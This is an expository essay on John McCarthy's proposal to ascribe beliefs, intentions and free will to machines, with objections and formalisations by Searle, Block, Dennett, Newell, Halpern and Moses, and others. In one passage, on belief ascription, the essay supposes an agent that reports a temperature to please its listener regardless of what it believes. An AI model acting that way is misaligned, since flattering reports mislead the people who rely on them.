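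Even so, a robot could not use this knowledge to predict what the others were about to do. A robot simulating its world step by step from inside it can only do so more slowly than the world runs, so the simulation never catches up with the present. No shortcut works in general either. If some method could predict every configuration ahead of time, one could build a robot that used it to predict its own next action and then did something else, making the prediction false. McCarthy compared this with Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will halt. Shortcuts exist for special cases, such as patterns that never change.

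McCarthy concluded that a successful robot would need programs that ascribe beliefs and purposes to its fellow robots and predict their reactions by assuming that they will do what they believe will achieve their goals. The designer could build in these programs, or the robot could arrive at such a theory by induction from experience and pass it on to others through an "educational system". It might also derive the theory from the physics of Life and the initial configuration, or discover how robots are built through experimental "biology".

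The rules of Life alone would not be enough for this derivation. Life can imitate any other cellular automaton if one treats large squares of its cells as single cells, so its rules permit infinitely many robot designs, with different psychologies. A robot would also have to find out which kinds of robot exist. McCarthy thought humans are in a similar position with respect to the brain, but a worse one overall, because they know neither the fundamental laws of their world nor its exact initial state.

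The example strongly supports one of the six reasons for ascribing beliefs. Even an observer with perfect knowledge of the laws and the starting point would not have time to predict everything by simulation. The case for beliefs and purposes in particular is weaker, and McCarthy said that he had no idea how to prove it mathematically. His argument rules out an exact shortcut that works for every configuration, but a robot might still do well with approximate ones, such as extrapolating from its neighbours' past behaviour. Ascribing beliefs and goals would work better if the other robots mostly acted rationally, which McCarthy made likely by supposing that someone had programmed them to pursue goals.

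## Objections to ascribing beliefs, and attempts to make the criteria exact, 1976–1997

### Suggestive names

In 1976, the year McCarthy drafted his criteria, the AI researcher Drew McDermott criticized programmers in his field for giving parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL and then treating the names as evidence of what those parts did. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, he called such names wishful mnemonics. *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces his advice that someone who has called a program's main loop UNDERSTAND should rename it G0034 and see whether they can still convince anybody that it carries out some part of understanding.

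*Truly Part of You*, on the site Read the Sequences, recounts another of his examples, a semantic network, which represents facts as labelled points joined by labelled links. The program's only information about happiness is a link recording that HAPPINESS IS-A STATE-OF-MIND. If the programmer renames STATE-OF-MIND as G1073, the network records only that happiness is a G1073, which shows that the English reader was supplying the rest of the meaning. The same objection applies to a list that a programmer has named BELIEFS.

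McCarthy's criteria pass this test, because the observer writes the belief predicate `B(s, p)` outside the program and none of the seven criteria refers to the programmer's names. If someone replaces every name in a program with a meaningless symbol, the machine still passes through corresponding states and does the same things, so a predicate that was good before is still good. The criteria also lead to McDermott's conclusion about happiness. If no output or later state depends on the link, a predicate that leaves out the belief accounts for just as much and is better by the economy criterion.

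Renaming affects some terms more than others. If `want` becomes G1 throughout the Advice Taker, the final rule still turns a sentence of the form G1(w) into action, so an observer could work out that G1 marks goals. A renamed `airport` would be harder to identify, because nothing in the premises distinguishes an airport from a harbour that one can reach by car. Only the routines that locate the machine and move it could connect the term with airports. McDermott's objection is therefore strongest against McCarthy's remark that programmers build mental qualities into their programs. The designer's intentions can help someone find a fault, but they are not evidence that the design succeeded.

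### Searle's objection to the thermostat

The philosopher John Searle denied that manipulating symbols, however good the program, is enough to give a machine mental states. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued against what he called strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands and that its program explains how people understand. He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a book of rules in English. He matches the shapes of the characters according to the rules and produces answers to Chinese questions that nobody can tell from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it does not understand Chinese either.

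Some of Searle's opponents replied that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and still understand nothing. He added that if a certain kind of input and output with a program in between were enough for understanding, the stomach would understand too, since one can describe digestion as information processing. A science of the mind has to distinguish mental systems from nonmental ones. Searle thought the difference must be intrinsic to the systems, because otherwise any observer could treat people as nonmental and hurricanes as mental.

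Searle took McCarthy's thermostat as a case where AI had lost the difference between things that have minds and things that don't. McCarthy had written that thermostats can be said to have beliefs, and that having beliefs seems to characterise most machines capable of solving problems. Searle read this as meaning that a "hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs in exactly the sense that our children have them, and that telephones, adding machines and light switches do too. Real beliefs, in his account, have propositional content and a direction of fit. They are supposed to match the world, whereas desires are satisfied when the world comes to match them. Beliefs can also be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. If a theory gives beliefs to thermostats, Searle argued, then "the mind is everywhere" and the theory cannot explain what distinguishes minds from livers. He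 acknowledged that he was asserting without argument that thermostats have no beliefs, which he regarded as one of the facts from which the study of the mind begins.

In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy (1980) replied that Searle had misunderstood him and that he did not hold the "pantheistic" view that all machinery has beliefs. He thought it useful to ascribe beliefs to a system only when somebody's knowledge about the system is best expressed that way, and only if the beliefs satisfy conditions like his criteria of 1979. Thermostats sometimes qualify. For example, an adult can tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. The child already knows what it is to fool someone and can use that knowledge to predict what the furnace will do.

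McCarthy was right that Searle had stretched his words, since telephones and light switches do not solve problems. But the seven criteria do not clearly exclude a light switch. An observer could say that the switch gets the belief that somebody wants light from its input, and acts on it with the goal of providing light. The further requirement of usefulness excludes the switch, because anyone who knows that up means on gains nothing from the mental description. Whether a machine meets this requirement therefore depends on what the observer knows. For example, the remark about the candle helps a child but is of no use to a heating engineer looking at the same thermostat.

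McCarthy accepted this consequence. In *Ascriptionism* (1983), a set of notes, he proposed to regard belief as an ascription rather than an intrinsic property, which Searle had said a science of the mind could not do. The commentary therefore answers the complaint that beliefs are everywhere, but it does not supply the intrinsic difference Searle demanded.

### Arbitrary interpretations and the man in the room

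Even if belief is an ascription, there are limits on what observers may ascribe. In his 1986 letter to Dennett, McCarthy wrote that objects produced by neither design nor natural selection almost never have a nontrivial intentional interpretation. On this view, nobody could successfully ascribe mental states to a hurricane, because no set of beliefs and goals would account for its path.

In notes on Searle from the same year, McCarthy (1986) applied the argument from cryptograms to the Chinese room. If someone pairs the Chinese characters, in dictionary order, with English words in alphabetical order, the conversation turns into strings of English words that follow no rules anyone could state briefly. A correct interpretation also makes sense of new material, which is how code-breakers know they have succeeded. This is a good reply to the claim that symbols can be given any meaning, but it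 does not show that they mean anything to the machine. Searle held that whatever meaning a computer's symbols appear to have exists only in the minds of its programmers and users, and he could accept that those people have only one sensible interpretation.

McCarthy also disagreed with Searle about who or what is supposed to understand Chinese. He compared the man who has memorised the rules, and the process the man carries out in his head, to Stevenson's Mr. Hyde and Dr. Jekyll, who share a body. Everyone agrees that the man understands no Chinese, but McCarthy contended that the process does, provided that certain other conditions for understanding are met. McCarthy (1987), in *Themes from John Searle*, connected this with ordinary practice in computing. Programmers credit a program's abilities to the program itself, not to the hardware or to the interpreter, a second program that carries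 out the first one's instructions one by one. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* had already suggested that it is hard to ascribe beliefs to a computer's basic hardware considered without its program.

Searle anticipated a reply of this kind. He wrote that if the man contains two subsystems, they are not even remotely alike, because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers and the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. McCarthy's distinction between the man and the process shows that the man's ignorance does not settle whether the process understands. The distinction gives no positive reason to think that it does, and McCarthy relied on his general criteria to supply one.

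Searle and McCarthy disagreed most directly about machines whose programs people know. Searle agreed that if a robot behaved like a person over a wide range of situations, it would be rational to ascribe mental states to it. But he would withdraw the ascription on learning that a formal program produced the behaviour, because the observer could then explain it without mental states. McCarthy had given six reasons for ascribing beliefs to a program even when its complete listing is available. These reasons count against Searle's claim that knowing the program makes mental states unnecessary to the explanation, since having the listing seldom enables anyone to predict or explain what the program does next. They do not answer his further claim that following formal rules could never produce understanding, however useful observers find it to ascribe beliefs.

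In 1987 McCarthy offered a concession "because of the vigor of the objections", especially Searle's. He would speak of weak mental qualities, meaning properties of a machine's internal state that correlate with its behaviour in some of the ways that a person's genuine mental qualities correlate with the person's behaviour. A machine could have a few weak beliefs and goals and little else. He argued that a simple thermostat differs only in degree from a system like his imaginary climate controller, which its users would need mental terms to understand. He then admitted that he was not clear about the distinction between weak and genuine mental qualities. Searle would not have accepted a scale from weak to genuine, because he held that a computer has no understanding at all, rather than a partial understanding like his own of German.

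McCarthy agreed with part of Searle's attack on strong AI. He wrote that a program that understands is no more a theory of understanding than a man who understands is. Such a program at best illustrates a theory, and a useful theory would have to contain more than the statement that a certain program understands stories about restaurants.

### Block's lookup machine

While Searle objected to programs in general, the philosopher Ned Block objected to one very simple program and granted that others might be intelligent. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, criticised the view that a machine is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone types. He pointed out that people can type only finitely many sequences of sentences in an hour. In principle, a large team could pick out all the sequences in which one party's contributions make sense and store them on tape. To get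 consistent results, the team might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. When he types C, it finds a conversation that begins with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence. For an hour, it replies as sensibly as Aunt Bertha, but Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compared the machine to a man who plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

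Nobody could build this machine. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, allows the interrogator 500 characters per message. Even with only 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10⁷⁰⁰ possible full-length opening messages. The table would also have to store the timing of each reply, since Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. McDermott notes that McCarthy had mentioned a lookup machine in 1956, long before Block. McCarthy and Shannon concluded at the time that a definition of thinking must refer to how a machine arrives at its responses.

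It is less clear that McCarthy's 1979 criteria contain such a condition. They refer to the machine's states, and in Block's machine a state is a position in a stored conversation. An observer could ascribe to each position the beliefs Aunt Bertha would have if the conversation had gone that way. These beliefs would include the obvious consequences of what she has said and heard. They would change reasonably as the interrogator tells her things, be about as consistent as hers would be, and include the sentences the machine asserts. The first criterion requires the beliefs to include obvious consequences, but does not require the machine to have derived them.

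The economy criterion does not exclude this predicate either. If anything, it favours the ascription that Block thought absurd. Ascribing no beliefs at all would give a smaller predicate, but one that does not account for the replies. Ascribing a separate belief about which reply comes next at each position would require an astronomical number of beliefs, whereas Aunt Bertha's are few enough for one person to hold.

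McDermott similarly argues that people who would ascribe mental states to a program that models a human mind should also ascribe them to a table made from it, which may be only an optimised version of the program. He imagines that cognitive scientists have written an ordinary program of this kind, and that an automatic procedure then converts it into the table without anyone acting out the replies. If the program is deterministic, the conversation so far determines its state. An observer can therefore ascribe to each position in the table the beliefs that the program would have had at that point, and explain the table's replies equally well.

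Block's own table has a different history, since people did think up its replies. But McCarthy's condition `β(W, M, B)` refers only to a world, a machine and a belief predicate, not to the machine's history. Anyone who wants to exclude Block's machine and keep the criteria must add a condition. It could require the machine itself to reach its beliefs by some process of inference. Or it could require the program to be of reasonable size, so that it compresses information about the world, a proposal by David Dowe and Alan Hájek that McDermott discusses. This would extend McCarthy's idea of economy from the ascription to the machine. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, reveals its lack of intelligence.

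### Rival ascriptions and approximate concepts

In McDermott's example, one set of beliefs fits two very different mechanisms. Critics also worried about the converse, that very different sets of beliefs might fit the same mechanism. Dennett (1981) discussed this problem in *True Believers*, using McCarthy's thermostat. The same device, connected to other equipment, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in the device itself makes its states about temperature. Dennett then imagined giving it more ways to learn about the room, such as seeing whether people are shivering, and more ways to act on it, such as ordering fuel. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs the device could do and fewer situations in which its states would make sense. Complicated systems therefore do not share the simple thermostat's ambiguity. McCarthy had reached the same conclusion by comparing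 short and long cryptograms.

*True Believers* also contains Dennett's best-known definition, that a true believer is any system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in abundance from the intentional stance. He excluded a lectern in a lecture hall. One could ascribe to it the belief that it is at the centre of the civilised world and the desire to stay there, and so predict that it will not move, but everybody could predict that already. This is close to McCarthy's reason for ascribing no beliefs to a stone.

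In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett explained what makes such a pattern more than a convenient fiction. A pattern exists in some data if the data can be described in less space than a list of every item would take. One of his examples was Life, the world in which McCarthy had placed his robots. A glider is a group of five cells that reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. Someone who knows about gliders can predict where one will be after four thousand steps without calculating the state of any cell, provided nothing gets in its way. Dennett thought beliefs were real in the same sense. An observer who ignored them would miss a pattern that others could use to predict behaviour.

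But Dennett did not expect the pattern always to be unique. Real data contain exceptions, and an observer can accept more exceptions in return for a simpler description. Two observers might choose differently and ascribe substantially different beliefs to the same person. Both could predict much of what that person did, and Dennett held that there might be no deeper fact to show which observer was right. McCarthy's formal version of the economy criterion does not settle such a case. It compares two predicates only when one contains all the beliefs of the other and both account for the same changes and outputs, but Dennett's two observers disagree about which outputs to treat as exceptions.

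Under McCarthy's rule for single beliefs, when there are rival ascriptions, the machine keeps the beliefs that they share. If the rivals differ only in a detail, it keeps nearly all of them. Dennett's more radical cases could leave very few, and McCarthy's main argument that such cases are rare is the comparison with cryptograms.

*Ascriptionism* gives a further reason not to expect exact answers. McCarthy imagines a child who says, "Fido thinks the bone is in my left hand." The child has not adopted a definition of the form "X believes Y if and only if ...", and in some situations he would be puzzled about whether to ascribe a belief. His answer may even be influenced by something that has just happened, which everyone, including the child, will later agree was irrelevant. McCarthy concluded that belief is "essentially approximate". It is a term in an informal theory, and its use depends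 on how people use the whole theory. He recommended studying central cases, on which almost everyone agrees, and the relations of belief to wants and intentions, instead of seeking the exact boundary of each concept.

The notes compare the child with a physicist who ascribes momentum or entropy. Neither can directly observe what he ascribes, but ascribing it helps him make sense of what he does observe. The comparison supports the claim that belief is a useful concept, but not the claim that it resists definition, since physicists define momentum exactly. McCarthy's favourite example, the thermostat, also fits poorly with the advice to study central cases. People disagree about whether a thermostat has beliefs, while hardly anyone disputes that dogs have some beliefs about bones.

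### Newell's knowledge level

McCarthy thought the general idea of belief should stay vague, but he also wrote that particular programs would need precise axioms for it. Others later made parts of his idea exact. Some of them developed logics that take belief and intention as basic notions, but such a logic does not by itself determine which beliefs a given machine has.

Allen Newell, who helped create the Logic Theory Machine, came closer to that problem in *The Knowledge Level* (1982). He added a level above the program to those at which engineers already described a computer. At this level, the system is an agent with goals, possible actions and a body of knowledge. Its behaviour follows one law, the principle of rationality: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. Newell defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe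 to the agent so that its behaviour follows from this principle. It is not a data structure, and a programmer can represent the same knowledge in many ways.

Newell turned McCarthy's criterion of rational action into a definition. Like McCarthy, he recognised that the resulting description is incomplete, because the principle often doesn't determine what an agent will do. He did not provide a procedure for inferring an agent's knowledge from its behaviour, or a test to show that no body of knowledge fits that behaviour.

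### Knowledge in distributed systems

Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses gave an exact definition for a different purpose in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990). A distributed system consists of several processes, such as programs on different computers, that communicate by sending messages. The local state of a process contains everything it has recorded. A global state consists of the local states of all the processes together with the state of their surroundings. Once a designer has specified which global states can occur, the definition is short:

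`Process i knows p in global state g if and only if p holds in every possible global state in which i has the same local state as in g.`

Suppose a room's temperature sensor works in whole degrees, is accurate to within one degree, and now reads 18. Its local state is the reading. If we write each global state as (actual temperature, reading), the states compatible with this reading are (17, 18), (18, 18) and (19, 18). The room is below 20 degrees in all three, so the sensor knows that it is below 20. The sensor does not know that the room is at 18, even if it is, because the temperature is 17 or 19 in the other two states.

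What the sensor knows depends on the designer's list of possible states. If the list also includes a fault that makes the sensor read three degrees too low, a reading of 18 is compatible with every temperature from 17 to 22. The sensor then no longer knows that the room is below 20, even when it is working perfectly. Under Halpern and Moses's definition, a process can never know something false, because the actual global state is always among those compatible with its local state, whereas McCarthy's belief predicate can ascribe a false belief to a faulty thermostat.

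Under this definition, a process also knows all the logical consequences of what it knows. If p holds in all the compatible states and q follows from p, then q holds in all of them too, so the process knows q. A theorem of arithmetic holds in every state, so the sensor knows all the theorems of arithmetic. A process that stores the product of two large primes knows the primes, even if it has no program for factoring, because they are the same in every state compatible with that product. The definition does not take into account the time and effort needed to compute a consequence.

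The definition ascribes self-knowledge just as easily. The set of compatible global states depends only on the local state, so it is the same in every state in the set. If the sensor does not know that the room is at 18, this ignorance is a fact in all three states, so the sensor knows that it does not know. McCarthy, by contrast, had said that a thermostat has no introspective beliefs. Even a stone has knowledge under this definition. If it has a single local state, every global state is compatible with it, so it knows everything that is true in all of them, including all of arithmetic. These results would be absurd as claims about what the stone or the sensor has worked out, but they are harmless to a designer who remembers that the definition describes the information in a state from outside.

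The definition has the advantage of applying to every kind of machine. McCarthy had thought it impossible to give one general formula for what any machine believes in any state. This definition comes close to such a formula for knowledge, though only after somebody has specified the possible global states. It also connects knowledge with action without mentioning goals. Suppose an alarm depends only on the sensor's reading and must sound only when the room is below 20 degrees. If the alarm works correctly, the sensor knows that the room is below 20 whenever the alarm sounds. Otherwise, in some possible state with the same reading, the alarm would sound even though the room was at 20 degrees or above.

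Halpern and Moses used the definition to prove results about what systems can do. In one well-known problem, two generals on opposite hills will win only if they attack together, and they communicate by messengers whom the enemy may capture. The first general sends a proposed time. When the message arrives, the second general knows the time, but the first does not know that he knows it. The second can send a confirmation, but he does not know whether it arrived, and every further confirmation leaves its sender with the same uncertainty. Halpern and Moses showed that a coordinated attack requires common knowledge, which means that both generals know the plan, both know that both know it, and so on through every level. Messages that may get lost cannot create common knowledge, however many the generals send.

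### Beliefs inferred from choices

Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz wanted to ascribe beliefs to machines that can be false and that explain what the machines do. Brafman and Tennenholtz (1994), in *Belief Ascription and Mental-level Modelling*, observed that models using mental states are often easier to construct than models of programs or physical parts. They argued that such models have a complete meaning only when somebody has specified their components, how these change, and how they relate to one another and to behaviour. Brafman and Tennenholtz (1997), in *Modeling agents as qualitative decision makers*, presented their work as a formal version of the method of McCarthy and Newell. Their agent has beliefs, preferences and a decision strategy, which together determine its action. The observer reasons back from the agent's actions, looking for a model that is consistent with them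 and with his general background knowledge.

The beliefs are qualitative. Each is a set of situations that the agent treats as possible, without probabilities. For example, a heating controller might be in a room that is either cold or warm. The observer assumes that it ranks the outcomes from 0 (worst) to 3 (best). Leaving a cold room unheated scores 0 because the pipes may freeze, heating a warm room scores 1 because it wastes fuel, heating a cold room scores 2, and leaving a warm room alone scores 3. The observer also has to assume a decision rule, such as maximin, which picks the action whose worst outcome is best, or maximax, which picks the action whose best outcome is best.

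| What the controller treats as possible | Action under maximin | Action under maximax |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the room is cold | Heat | Heat |
| Only that the room is warm | Do not heat | Do not heat |
| Either | Heat | Do not heat |

If the observer assumes maximin and sees the heating stay off, the controller must believe the room is warm. That belief may be wrong, so the method allows false beliefs. If the heating comes on, the controller may believe the room is cold or have no opinion. In the spirit of McCarthy's economy criterion, an observer could choose the second, which commits the controller to less. If he assumes maximax instead, the heating coming on shows that the controller believes the room is cold, while the heating staying off means that it either believes the room is warm or has no opinion. A different ranking of the outcomes would also change the inferences.

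Some behaviour fits no belief. Suppose the controller can also heat the room with the windows open, and that this is worse than ordinary heating whether the room is cold or warm. Under either rule, no belief could lead the controller to choose this option. Brafman and Tennenholtz therefore asked which agents their method can model, and identified a class of "goal-seeking" agents for which a model always exists. McCarthy's second-order definition lacked such a guarantee. They also proposed two criteria for choosing among the models that fit, and found conditions under which these criteria select exactly one.

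In related work, Brafman and Tennenholtz asked when an observer may treat an agent's choices as the product of a particular decision rule. Their model was a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, which gives conditions under which a person's choices are those of someone maximising expected utility. *On the Foundations of Qualitative Decision Theory* (1996) proved a similar result for maximin, with two axioms that characterise the behaviour it can produce. *On the Axiomatization of Qualitative Decision Criteria* extended the approach to maximax and other rules, and characterised when one can ascribe qualitative beliefs to a maximin agent. An observer can use such axioms to test whether an agent's choices fit a decision rule, although a fit does not show that the agent contains anything like the rule.

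Measured against McCarthy's seven criteria, the two exact definitions have different gaps:

| Criterion | Halpern and Moses | Brafman and Tennenholtz |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious consequences | All consequences, however hard to find | All consequences, because a belief is a set of situations |
| Reasonable change | Follows from changes in the local state | Needs further assumptions about how beliefs carry over |
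| Consistency | Guaranteed, since knowledge is always true | Guaranteed if the agent treats at least one situation as possible |
| Rational action | No goals in the definition | Built in, given preferences and a decision rule |
| Sincere assertion | No special treatment | An assertion is one more action to explain |
| Introspective beliefs | Complete and automatic, even for a stone | None, if the situations describe only the surroundings |
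| Economy | No preference for fewer items of knowledge | Criteria for choosing among models that fit |

Neither definition includes McCarthy's restriction to obvious consequences, which would require some account of how much reasoning a machine can do. Neither includes his criterion of sincere assertion. Under Halpern and Moses's definition, a process can send the message "the room is at 18 degrees" without knowing that this is true. Under Brafman and Tennenholtz's definition, the same message is evidence of a belief only when combined with the agent's preferences. An agent that prefers true reports will send it when it believes the room is at 18 degrees, but one that prefers to please its listener may send it regardless of what it believes.

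## Intention and free choice in machines, 1979–2000

A machine that reports the wrong temperature may have a false belief, or it may be telling its listener what he wants to hear. An observer can tell which only by finding out what the machine intended. McCarthy's criteria for belief allow for goals, which they treat as beliefs such as "It would be good if the room were warmer". But a goal in this sense is not yet an intention, because people think many things would be good without intending to do anything about them. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy therefore defined intention separately, using a different kind of definition from the one he used for belief.

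### Deliberate action

McCarthy proposed calling a machine's output a deliberate action, rather than a mere occurrence, if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. For example, a delivery robot that turns left because it intends to reach the lift would have gone another way if it had intended something else. If the robot slides left on a wet floor, the slide isn't a deliberate action, because it would have happened whatever the robot intended.

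This definition relies on a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different, and it is unclear what else would have been different too. A robot with a different intention would probably have received a different order that morning, and might have been in another corridor. There is no single state of the world that matches the present one in everything except the intention.

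McCarthy's solution was to evaluate the counterfactual inside a theory that describes the situation by a few quantities, each of which can change independently of the others. The set of all combinations of their values is called a Cartesian product. In his example, a quantity u depends on three others, `u = f(x, y, z)`, with `f(1, 1, 1) = 3` and `f(2, 1, 1) = 5`. At present x, y and z are all 1, so u is 3. In this theory, if x were 2, u would be 5, because supposing that x is 2 means changing x and keeping y and z at 1.

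Outside the theory, somebody could object that if x were 2, y would be 3, so the relevant value would be `f(2, 3, 1)`, which need not be 5. The objector can still accept the equation as a law of nature, since it does not specify how x and y depend on each other. In the robot's case, x could be its intention, y the state of the floor and z the state of its motors. The robot's turn is deliberate if changing its intention alone would have changed the turn.

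McCarthy thought people often use counterfactuals in this way. In his example, one ski instructor says a student wouldn't have fallen if he had bent his knees in the turn. Another replies that the student fell because he didn't put his weight on his downhill ski. They watch a film of the fall and agree that the first instructor was right. According to McCarthy, they can agree without imagining an entire alternative world because they share a theory of skiing, and within that theory the answer may be quite rigorous.

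McCarthy was contrasting his account with that of the philosopher David Lewis, who analysed counterfactuals in 1973 using possible worlds. On Lewis's account, the first instructor is right if the student stays upright in the worlds that are most like ours except that he bends his knees. This requires judging whether, for instance, a world where he bends them on a sudden impulse is more like ours than one where he had a better lesson the day before. McCarthy suggested that his own treatment might be better because the theory determines the answer, and because evidence about other matters, such as how other skiers fall, can support the theory. But somebody still has to choose the quantities, and this choice partly determines the answer, as the judgment of similarity does in Lewis's account. McCarthy treated whether the student would have fallen as an internal question, to be settled within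 the theory, and whether to accept the theory as an external one.

The theories McCarthy had in mind are approximate. A theory of skiing predicts falls but not the position of every snowflake, and it applies only under certain conditions. In his sketch of how such a theory relates to a more detailed one, some states of the detailed theory correspond to states of the approximate theory, and certain quantities have the same value in both. The approximate theory may also contain quantities with no counterpart in the detailed one. Attempts to define these in terms of the complete state of the world produce a definition that looks arbitrary, or none at all. McCarthy warned that a useful concept like deliberate action "may seem to vanish if examined too closely", but he did not conclude that it was an illusion. He even defended old-fashioned psychologists who had divided the mind into a will, an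 intellect and other parts, since these terms might have precise definitions within a suitable theory.

McCarthy acknowledged that his proposal still lacked a formal account of how one theory approximates another, and that he had not yet looked for counterexamples to his analysis of counterfactuals.

### Intending and acting freely

McCarthy proposed a predicate `intends(actor, action, state)` governed by several axioms. One would state that a machine intends an action if it believes that it will perform the action and that it could do otherwise. He was tempted to make this condition the definition of intention but decided against it. The other axioms could then allow for intentions that arise in other ways.

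Even as one axiom among several, this counts too much as intention. A man who expects to lose his temper at a meeting, and believes that he could keep it, would count as intending to lose it. McCarthy mentioned the philosopher D. M. Armstrong's stricter view that an intention must include something like a servo-mechanism, a device that keeps correcting its course towards a target. On this view, the machine must be committed to performing the action one way or another. The man at the meeting has no such commitment, because if he stayed calm he would not look for another way to get angry. McCarthy thought there might be good reasons to keep several versions of intention in the same formalism.

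He defined free action relative to a theory in which beings do what they believe will advance their goals, and a belief of the form "I should do X now" causes the action. The action was free if changing this belief to "I shouldn't do X now" would have prevented it. A robot that leaves a room because it has concluded that it should leave does so freely. A robot that someone carries out of the room does not, because it would have left with either belief. The definition requires a theory in which one can change a single belief, but it does not require working out what the rest of the world would have been like.

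McCarthy hoped this would divide the problem of free will into a technical part and a controversial part. Once people accept a theory, whether a particular action was free is a technical question, though they can still argue about the theory. But his definition does not cover everything that people mean by freedom. Someone who hands over his wallet at gunpoint believes that he should hand it over, and would keep it if he believed otherwise, so his action counts as free under it. McCarthy also did not think he had dealt with praise and blame. To judge a machine's actions morally, one would need at least one moral axiom that was not just a statement of physical fact. One would also need a theory in which it made sense to say that the machine believed its action would harm someone, and such beliefs could not be ascribed to any machine of the time.

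### "I can, but I won't"

Two decades later, McCarthy (2000) returned to the subject in a paper on the free will that useful robots would need. Its motto, "I can, but I won't", came from his daughter Sarah when she was four. He distinguishes having choices from knowing about them. An agent's choices are everything it can achieve in a given situation, and they depend mainly on its position in the world. To know about these choices, the agent needs an internal structure that can represent them.

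To define what an agent can achieve, McCarthy revised an idea from his 1969 paper with Hayes, using finite automata, simple machines whose next state depends only on their present state and the signals they receive. He chose them because they are completely deterministic. In his example, three automata have whole numbers as states and all start at 0. Automaton 2 changes its state at each step according to this rule:

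`a2(t+1) = a2(t) + s1(t) + 2·s3(t)`

Here s1 and s3 are the signals from automata 1 and 3. Automaton 1 sends 2 at the first step and 1 at every later step, while automaton 3 always sends 0. Automaton 2 therefore goes from 0 to 2 at the first step, and because its state never decreases, it will never be in state 1.

One finds out what automaton 1 can do by disconnecting its output and letting an outsider choose the signals in its place. If the first signal were 1, automaton 2 would go to state 1. So automaton 1 can put automaton 2 in state 1, but it won't. Automaton 3 can't, because whatever it sends, the 2 from automaton 1 immediately takes automaton 2 past state 1. The difference between "won't" and "can't" is therefore definite even in a deterministic system. This makes McCarthy a compatibilist, someone who thinks free will is compatible with determinism.

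He argued that a robot should use this sense of "can" when it reasons about what to do. Until it finishes reasoning, it has not computed what it will do, so it is right to treat as possible anything that some sequence of its outputs would achieve.

What a person can do depends on where one makes the cut. If an outsider chose a man's joint movements, the man could jump over a building, because some sequence of movements would take him over it. If the outsider instead chose the nerve signals to the man's muscles, the man could not jump over the building, but he could ride a unicycle without having learned. McCarthy imagined a further cut just after an "organ of will", which makes decisions and passes them to the rest of the brain, where the man's knowledge is. With the cut there, the man cannot dial the President's private number, because he does not know it. McCarthy thought each of these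 notions of "can" was useful in some contexts. If one kept narrowing them, one would reach a notion on which people can do only what they actually do, and the word "can" would be superfluous.

How to divide a system into automata is also a choice. McCarthy imagined a Martian who looks at a room of people in a meeting and treats all the heads as one automaton and all the bodies as another. A second Martian, who divides the room into individual people, could reply that each head interacts much more closely with its own body than with the other heads, and will continue to do so after the meeting. McCarthy added that very few automata can be split into two parts that exchange only a few signals, so one that can is very unlikely to allow a second, different split of this kind. He concluded that our usual division of the world into people and things almost certainly has a unique and objective status.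 Like his comparison between beliefs and cryptograms, this argument is about what is probable among all possible systems, and it is less certain for a particular machine whose parts exchange a lot of information.

None of these automata knows what it can do. For that, McCarthy used sentences in the situation calculus, the formalism of situations and results that he and Hayes had introduced:

```
Possible(a, s) → Can(Result(a, s), s)

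Can(Result(a, s), s) ∧ Result(b, s) <good Result(a, s) → ¬WillDo(b, s)
```

The first rule is that the agent can bring about the result of any possible action. The second is that the agent will not do b if it can do a and the result of b is less good. Suppose a travel program can book a flight at nine or at noon, and the noon flight arrives too late. The program can derive from the first rule that it can book the noon flight, and from the second that it won't. The philosopher Patrick Suppes had suggested that complexity is essential to free action. McCarthy offered this short derivation as a counterexample, and thought that young children and quite simple computer systems could represent the reasoning in it.

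Free will in this sense comes in degrees. McCarthy ascribed none to a car, and a little to a chess program because it considers alternatives. An ordinary chess program scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score. It never considers the moves as a set, as a human player does when he calls a position cramped because few moves avoid disaster. A robot that could reason about its set of choices might conclude that it had too few, and act so as to have more next time. It could also learn from a sentence such as "Yesterday I could have made my reservation and got a cheap fare". McCarthy noted that East Germany had certainly deprived its citizens of choices, though not of whatever freedom quantum mechanics might provide. Considering the choices available partly makes up for the omission in his earlier definition, because a man facing a gun has fewer choices than before, even though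 he may still act on his own belief about what he should do.

### Cohen and Levesque: intention as a persistent goal

In 1987, the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intentions play a role in practical reasoning that beliefs and desires cannot fill. Someone who intends to go to Boston has to work out how to get there, rules out plans that would conflict with the trip, and is disposed to try again if her first attempt fails. In *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (1990), Cohen and Levesque turned this account into a formal theory and made Armstrong's requirement of commitment central to the definition of intention.

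Their logic describes the world as a set of possible courses of events. `(BEL x p)` means that p holds in every course of events that agent x believes possible. `(GOAL x p)` means that p holds in every course of events that x has chosen from among those. `(LATER p)` means that p is false now but will be true at some time, and `□¬p` means that p will never be true. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restates their definition of a persistent goal. With G as an abbreviation for `(GOAL x (LATER p))`, it reads:

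```
(P-GOAL x p) ≡ G ∧ (BEL x ¬p) ∧ (BEFORE ((BEL x p) ∨ (BEL x □¬p)) ¬G)
```

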